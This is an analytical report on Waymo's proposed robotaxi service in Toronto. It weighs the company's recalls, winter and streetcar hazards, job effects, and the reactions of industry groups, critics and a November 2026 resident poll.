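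California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department also cited an incident with highway patrol vehicles on Highway 280. A video showed a Waymo trying to pass officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets.

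Waymo filed its two newest recalls on 19 November, and they cover its entire driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. The hand-signal recall followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer.

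None of the closed-lane incidents affects Waymo's crash figures, because none involved a crash and the figures exclude freeways. Driving past cones into a closed lane usually causes no harm, but the car can hit a worker there. The incidents also show a risk specific to fleets, because cars with the same software can make the same mistake. Seven Waymos misread a row of cones on one day.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo acknowledged that its cars could stop for a school bus and then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had fixed the problem. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the update.

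NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, are also looking into a January 2026 crash in which a driverless Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Claims Journal reported no findings from either investigation.

Waymo describes its November recalls as "standard steps" in refining its technology and says its cars reduce injury crashes overall. Both claims can be true, and the injury record is better evidence of overall safety than a list of recalls. But two of the three behaviours persisted after Waymo thought it had fixed them, so Ontario has good reason to ask for notice of each correction and proof that it works on the road.

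### Snow, ice and salt

Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall. Its 271 million miles and the human benchmark therefore don't show how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers in a Toronto winter.

Winter makes almost every part of driving harder. Falling snow reflects lidar pulses and hides distant objects from cameras. Salty slush leaves a film on lenses when it dries. Snow covers lane markings, and snowbanks make the street narrower than it is on a map made in summer, which pushes parked cars and cyclists further into the lane. Radar works better in snow, but it gives a less detailed picture.

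The car also has to estimate how slippery the road is. At 40 km/h, a car needs about 9 metres to stop on dry pavement once the brakes are on, but it may need 30 metres on packed snow and more than 60 on ice. A system that detects a pedestrian correctly could still hit her if it calculates its stopping distance for dry pavement when the road is slippery.

Human drivers struggle with these conditions too, so Waymo needs to be safer than people driving on the same icy streets, even if it is less safe there than in Phoenix. That comparison will be difficult because the distance figures behind Waymo's benchmark are annual averages. Someone would have to estimate how far Torontonians drive on snowy days, when many leave the car at home.

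It is unclear how much Waymo had driven in snow with nobody at the wheel by late 2026, or what limits it had set on such driving. On its Toronto page, Waymo describes winter capability as unfinished, saying it is "building" its sixth-generation system to operate safely in diverse weather. In 2025 it announced plans for Denver, Detroit and Minneapolis. Driverless results from a full winter in any of those cities would be much more useful to Ontario than results from another hundred million miles in California.

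Waymo's American Jaguars use its fifth-generation system, while the Ojai van uses the sixth. If Waymo uses Jaguars with the older system for its first Toronto winter, it will learn about the city's streets and snowbanks, but less about how the newer sensors perform in salt and slush. Ontario should ask which generation of the system produced any winter evidence Waymo submits.

Waymo's response to floods suggests how it might deal with weather it can't yet handle. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads a car might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. While it worked on a permanent remedy, Waymo updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on its service. All affected vehicles had this interim fix by 20 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026).

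The same approach would be sensible in Toronto, where Waymo could keep its cars off the road during freezing rain. This would make the service less useful, since many people most want a taxi during a snowstorm. The cars would also still need to handle some winter weather, because a squall can start while a car is on the Gardiner Expressway with a passenger, and the car would then have to drive through it to somewhere safe.

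### Streetcars, cyclists and roadworks

Waymo has some experience with streetcars. San Francisco has them, California also has a rule about stopping behind them, and Waymo's cars have presumably encountered many in their 82.4 million driverless miles in the Bay Area. But Toronto's streetcar network is much larger, and Waymo's 11 crash types don't include one for streetcars. If a car hit a passenger stepping off a streetcar, the passenger would probably count as a pedestrian, and a near miss wouldn't count at all.

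The school-bus defect is the most relevant evidence on how Waymo's cars might handle Ontario's open-door rule for streetcars. Both situations require a driver to stop behind a large vehicle and wait until people are out of the way. Waymo's cars recognised the buses and stopped, but some moved off too soon. At a streetcar stop on Dundas Street, a car making the same mistake could pass the open doors just as a slower passenger steps down.

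Judging when to wait may be harder around a streetcar than around a school bus. A school bus's flashing red lights and stop arm give the software a clear signal, whereas with a streetcar the software must watch the doors and also check whether everyone has reached the side of the street. The ministry could ask Waymo to show how it corrected the school-bus fault and whether the correction also applies to streetcars.

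The evidence on cyclists is better. Waymo had nine crashes that injured a cyclist, compared with 65 expected from the benchmark. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is probably at least 70 per cent. Toronto has additional hazards, however. A cyclist's wheel can catch in a streetcar track, so riders often turn sharply to cross the rails at a safer angle. A driverless car may leave too little room if its software predicts that they will continue straight. Cyclists also move into traffic when snow blocks the bike lane.

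Waymo's handling of roadworks is harder to judge. Its recalls concern how its cars handle closed freeway lanes, and the same problem could well occur on the Gardiner Expressway during its repairs. If the Registrar wanted to keep Waymo off the expressway until the company had a proven remedy, the obvious way would be to attach a condition to the driverless approval.

Cars usually travel more slowly on ordinary city streets, which gives the system more time to react and makes a mistake less dangerous. But downtown construction sites change from day to day, and police officers or traffic agents often direct vehicles around them. Waymo's recall over hand signals is relevant because a passing truck or streetcar could easily hide an officer for a few seconds. A human driver would normally remember the officer was there and wait.

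### Ontario's experience with shuttles

Ontario's own trials of automated passenger vehicles are of little help in judging Waymo. A shuttle crashed in Whitby, in Durham Region, in December 2021 and seriously injured its attendant, but police reportedly concluded that the attendant was driving it manually at the time.

Toronto had been preparing a trial of the same model, the Olli, to connect the West Rouge neighbourhood with a commuter train station. The city suspended the trial after the Whitby crash. It then cancelled the project when the manufacturer, Local Motors, went out of business in January 2022.

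The Whitby crash is not good evidence of how a Waymo drives itself. The Olli was a small, slow shuttle built for a fixed route with an attendant on board. Waymo's Jaguar chooses its own route across a city, drives at normal traffic speeds and can do both with nobody inside. Local Motors also had nothing like Waymo's driving record or money.

The Whitby crash is more relevant to Waymo's current operations in Toronto, where people drive its cars manually. If the police account is right, the danger came from a person controlling an unusual vehicle, not from the automation. That would be a reason to require driver training, which Ontario's standard terms do not include.

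## How have the industry group, critics and residents reacted?

Industry and technology groups have mostly welcomed Waymo's plans for Toronto. A volunteer group of technology workers, supported by some drivers and transit riders, wants governments to pause the plans. In a November 2026 poll, most residents accepted tests with a person at the wheel, but about half opposed paid driverless rides. None of these groups or residents can approve or block Waymo's tests, but they could influence the rules that the province and the city would have to write before a 2028 launch.

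### AUVSI Maple Canada

The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI) is a non-profit for organisations and professionals who work on military and civilian drones, robots and self-driving vehicles. It began in the United States in 1972 and now includes more than 400 organisations. Its Canadian chapter, AUVSI Maple Canada, started in July 2026 and is based in Hamilton, Ontario, according to *Autonomous vehicle group AUVSI looks to make big changes to Canadian industry* (Vorano, 2026).

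The chapter's president, Zeeshan Qadri, is a marketing manager at the auto-parts company Litens. He wants to map Canada's supply chain for automated vehicles and identify the gaps, and he thinks the country might catch up with the United States and China in ten years if it starts investing now. The chapter also advises governments on policy and wants municipalities to agree on common rules. Qadri named Niagara Region and the City of Vaughan, which borders Toronto, as already supporting the idea.

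It is unclear whether Waymo belongs to the chapter or to its parent association. Either way, Qadri speaks for an industry that would gain from more automated vehicles in Ontario, so we shouldn't treat his welcome as an independent judgement on safety.

He welcomed the plan in an interview with Vorano for the trade site Electric Autonomy, published three days after Waymo's announcement. Safety was one of his main reasons. He said that "three or four years ago" there would have been concern about how the vehicles performed, which implies he thinks the technology has since matured. Vorano was more cautious, writing in summary that Waymo will still have to convince governments on safety.

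### Did crashes fall in the cities where Waymo launched?

Qadri told Vorano that "wherever they launched Waymo, it reduced the rate of accidents in that city". Nobody appears to have shown this. The published crash studies compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. They don't compare a city's total crashes before and after Waymo arrived.

The same is true of Waymo's (2026) September estimate that its cars had prevented 841 injury crashes over about 270 million miles. That figure sounds closer to Qadri's claim, but it depends on an estimate of how many injury crashes people would have had driving those miles.

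Some of those miles didn't replace anyone's driving, though. A passenger might otherwise have taken the subway or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips. That adds traffic. Even so, Waymo's injury rate is only about 18 per cent of the human benchmark, so it would reduce the total number of injury crashes as long as more than 18 per cent of its distance replaced ordinary driving. (This ignores any effect on other drivers, such as someone who swerves around a hesitant robotaxi.)

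Qadri may therefore be right about the direction of the effect, but it would be too small to see in a city's totals. Suppose a city has 10,000 injury crashes a year and Waymo takes over 1 per cent of the driving there. An 82 per cent lower injury rate on that share would prevent about 82 crashes a year. Chance alone would typically change the city's total by 100 or more from one year to the next, even without bad winters or new speed limits.

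Qadri's claim is plausible but not yet proven. A fair test would compare crash trends in cities with Waymo to those in similar cities without it, once robotaxis make up a much larger share of traffic.

The Toronto magazine Spacing quoted a more careful version of the safety argument from Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon. If Waymo's results are a guide to automated vehicles in general, he said, the United States may be on the way to eliminating traffic deaths as a leading cause of death.

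### Other supporters

The Toronto chapter of Build Canada, a policy group founded by technology entrepreneurs, welcomed Waymo's announcement. Build Canada had already published a memo urging Toronto to adopt self-driving cars early, McLauchlan reported. Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby group whose funders have included Google, pointed to possible economic and job benefits.

Uber, the best-known ride-hailing company, will probably offer little opposition to driverless taxis in principle. Laura Miller, Uber Canada's head of policy and communications, told Casaletto that the company expects human drivers and automated vehicles to work "side by side". Uber has partnerships with more than 30 automated-vehicle companies, including Toronto's Waabi, so it has its own reasons to want Ontario to allow driverless taxis. It also called for safety standards.

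Waymo appeals to Torontonians mainly on safety and access. It says on its Toronto page that it can make travel easier for people who can't drive because of a disability, and that its cars will complement public transit. The access argument would be stronger if Waymo committed to wheelchair-accessible cars in Toronto, since the city's current rule wouldn't require them from a company without drivers.

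Waymo has responded in fairly general terms to doubts about heavy traffic and bad weather. In the Canadian Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company is committed to safer streets and more accessible mobility, but she did not explain how the cars will cope with a snowstorm.

Steven Waslander, who directs a robotics laboratory at the University of Toronto, expects fully driverless vehicles in Canadian cities sooner than many people think. In The Safety Mag's *Autonomous vehicles could be coming to Canadian roads*, he called the timing "totally dependent on Waymo's business strategy". But it also depends on the province, whose pilot ends before Waymo's target date.

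### The critics' case

The most organised opposition comes from Technologists for Democracy, a Toronto volunteer group made up mostly of technology workers. It formed in June 2025 because Magna's delivery vehicles were recording pedestrians' faces. Khasir Hean, an organiser, spoke to councillors about those vehicles and described the experience in *My First Time Speaking at Toronto City Hall*.

This time the group appealed directly to the province, with an open letter to Ontario's transportation minister in spring 2026 and a petition that goes to the ministry. By late July the letter had 133 signatures, according to Technologists for Democracy's *TfD Weekly* (2026). That is a small number for a city of about three million, but the signatories were a fairly broad range of people, including software engineers, professors, urban planners, three Uber drivers, a courier and a bus driver. TTC Riders,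 a transit advocacy group, and RideFair, which campaigns on ride-hailing, also endorsed the letter.

*Tell Doug Ford* (Hean, 2026), the campaign's main page, lists objections that include lost transit riders and congestion from empty cars. The other concerns relate more directly to Waymo's approvals.

**Safety.** Hean cites reports of Waymos passing school buses in Austin, and of services shutting down during blackouts and heavy rain. The school-bus concern is well founded, since Waymo recalled its software over that fault and American regulators are still checking the fix. Shutting down in heavy rain is a much weaker criticism, because a careful operator should stop when the weather exceeds its system's limits. Blackouts are a stronger one if the cars stop in the road. The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter that thinks Waymo is far safer than the average driver, listed among the company's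 blunders power outages that left its cars stuck in traffic.

**Consultation.** Hean writes that Ontarians "are not getting their voices heard". McLauchlan reported that, on the day of Waymo's announcement, the group urged officials to pause the rollout and consult residents. This is a fair complaint about the process, because Ontario doesn't appear to have consulted the public before it admitted Waymo. But a pause would deprive the province of evidence from this winter's tests. Ontario could consult residents about driverless cars while the supervised tests continue.

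**Data.** The group worries that Canadians' data could be at risk because American technology companies share data with law enforcement. Canada's federal privacy law only partly addresses this, because it can't stop an American court from ordering an American company to hand over video. Limiting how long Waymo keeps identifiable images would reduce the risk more directly, because Waymo can't hand over images it has deleted. The Registrar could probably make this limit a condition of approval.

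Hean fears that Uber, Lyft and taxi drivers will lose their work, and that the jobs that replace theirs will go to engineers in California and low-paid data labellers and support staff abroad. Mayor Olivia Chow has also worried about taxi and ride-hailing jobs, according to The Peak. Technologists for Democracy advertised an August discussion, the *Say No to Waymo Labour Webinar*, with Earla Phillips, a driver for 11 years and vice-president of the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario. Her involvement doesn't mean the association has endorsed the campaign.

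Waymo and Element respond to concerns about lost driving jobs by citing the hundreds of local jobs they expect to create. Whether those would make up for the losses depends mostly on fleet size. If a full-time driver makes 80 trips a week and a Waymo makes 125, as in the United States, 100 Waymos would do the work of about 156 drivers, and 1,000 would do the work of about 1,560. Hundreds of new jobs could offset the loss of 156 driving jobs but probably not 1,560, and displaced drivers wouldn't necessarily get them.

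### What residents told pollsters

Liaison Strategies, a Canadian polling firm, surveyed 1,000 Toronto residents on 14 and 15 November 2026. It used automated calls to random landline and mobile numbers, and weighted the answers by age, gender and region to match the 2021 census. The margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Wilson and Casaletto (2026), in *Most Torontonians back Waymo testing, new poll shows*, reported these results:

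| Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Letting Waymo test with a human driver | 64% support |
| Allowing paid rides with no human driver | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Choice of ride if both cost $20 and arrive together | 71% a car with a driver, 15% Waymo |
| Choice of ride if Waymo is $5 cheaper | 59% a car with a driver, 27% Waymo |
| Effect on people walking or cycling | 45% more dangerous, 19% safer |
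| Biggest concern | 24% snow and ice, 22% pedestrian and cyclist safety |

Thirty per cent of respondents were strongly opposed to paid driverless rides, while 13 per cent were strongly in favour. Support was 47 per cent among people aged 18 to 34 and 22 per cent among those 65 and older.

The opponents' 15-point lead is well outside the margin of error. Their majority among all residents is less certain, since the true figure could be as low as 48 per cent. Winter ranks first among the concerns, but its two-point lead could easily be chance in a sample of this size.

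Liaison also asked what should happen next:

- 35 per cent would keep testing with a driver and allow no public driverless rides;
- 30 per cent would try driverless rides in selected areas;
- 18 per cent would end testing;
- 11 per cent would allow an ongoing paid service.

About 41 per cent of residents would accept some driverless rides for the public, and 53 per cent would accept none for now. The critics can fairly say that most residents aren't ready for Waymo's planned service, but only 18 per cent want Waymo's current tests to end.

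Wilson wrote that residents would let Waymo test "only if a human driver remains behind the wheel". That goes a little further than the reported answers, because the question about empty driver's seats was about paid rides. A person might oppose those but accept driverless tests on a quiet street. A direct question about driverless testing, which is Waymo's next step, would have been more useful to the ministry.

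The answers to Liaison's price questions probably overstate Waymo's appeal. The Peak reported in the spring that Waymo's rides still cost more than Uber's or Lyft's, and Liaison apparently didn't ask about a Waymo ride that cost more. But Waymo doesn't need most passengers to prefer it, since even 15 per cent of a large city's ride-hailing customers could keep a small fleet busy.

Liaison Strategies made its calls only days after California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and most respondents had probably never ridden in a driverless car. The firm says in *Toronto* (2026) that it was the most accurate pollster in the 2025 Ontario election. That is a good reason to trust its sampling, but it doesn't show how firmly people hold opinions about a service they haven't tried.

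### How these views could affect the approvals

The Registrar mainly has to decide whether testing will be safe, so a poll or petition is a weak reason to refuse Waymo. But the public's concerns could still influence the conditions of an approval. Residents named snow and ice slightly more often than any other concern, and Waymo's published evidence is weakest on winter driving. Ontario would address both problems if the Registrar required winter results before approving driverless tests and the ministry published a summary of them.

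Jobs matter more to the cabinet, which would have to make the rules for any service after October 2027. A public comment period on those rules would be the critics' best opportunity to influence them. The ministry received only eight responses to its 2021 proposals, so even a few dozen detailed submissions from drivers, disabled passengers and privacy experts would stand out. Supporters will presumably write too. AUVSI Maple Canada wants common rules across municipalities, which could conflict with a special cap for Toronto.

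Angry motorists may have more influence on the premier than any organised group. McGrath noted that Waymo has been making its cautious cars more assertive. Cars that wait a long time for a gap on Dundas Street annoy the drivers behind them, but pushing into gaps could frighten the cyclists and pedestrians whom residents already worry about.

The poll makes it somewhat easier politically for councillors to take their time over the licensing changes that paid driverless rides would probably need. It doesn't give them a clear mandate, though, and McGrath noted that candidates in October's municipal election had hardly discussed Waymo. A trial in selected areas is the obvious compromise, but on the November figures it would still lack majority support.

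Residents may soon have a chance to speak to councillors about Waymo's plans. In 2025, City of Toronto staff recommended reporting to a council committee by the end of 2026 on what the city had learned from Magna's vehicles. Members of the public can usually address such committees, as Hean did over Magna, and the discussion would almost certainly turn to Waymo.
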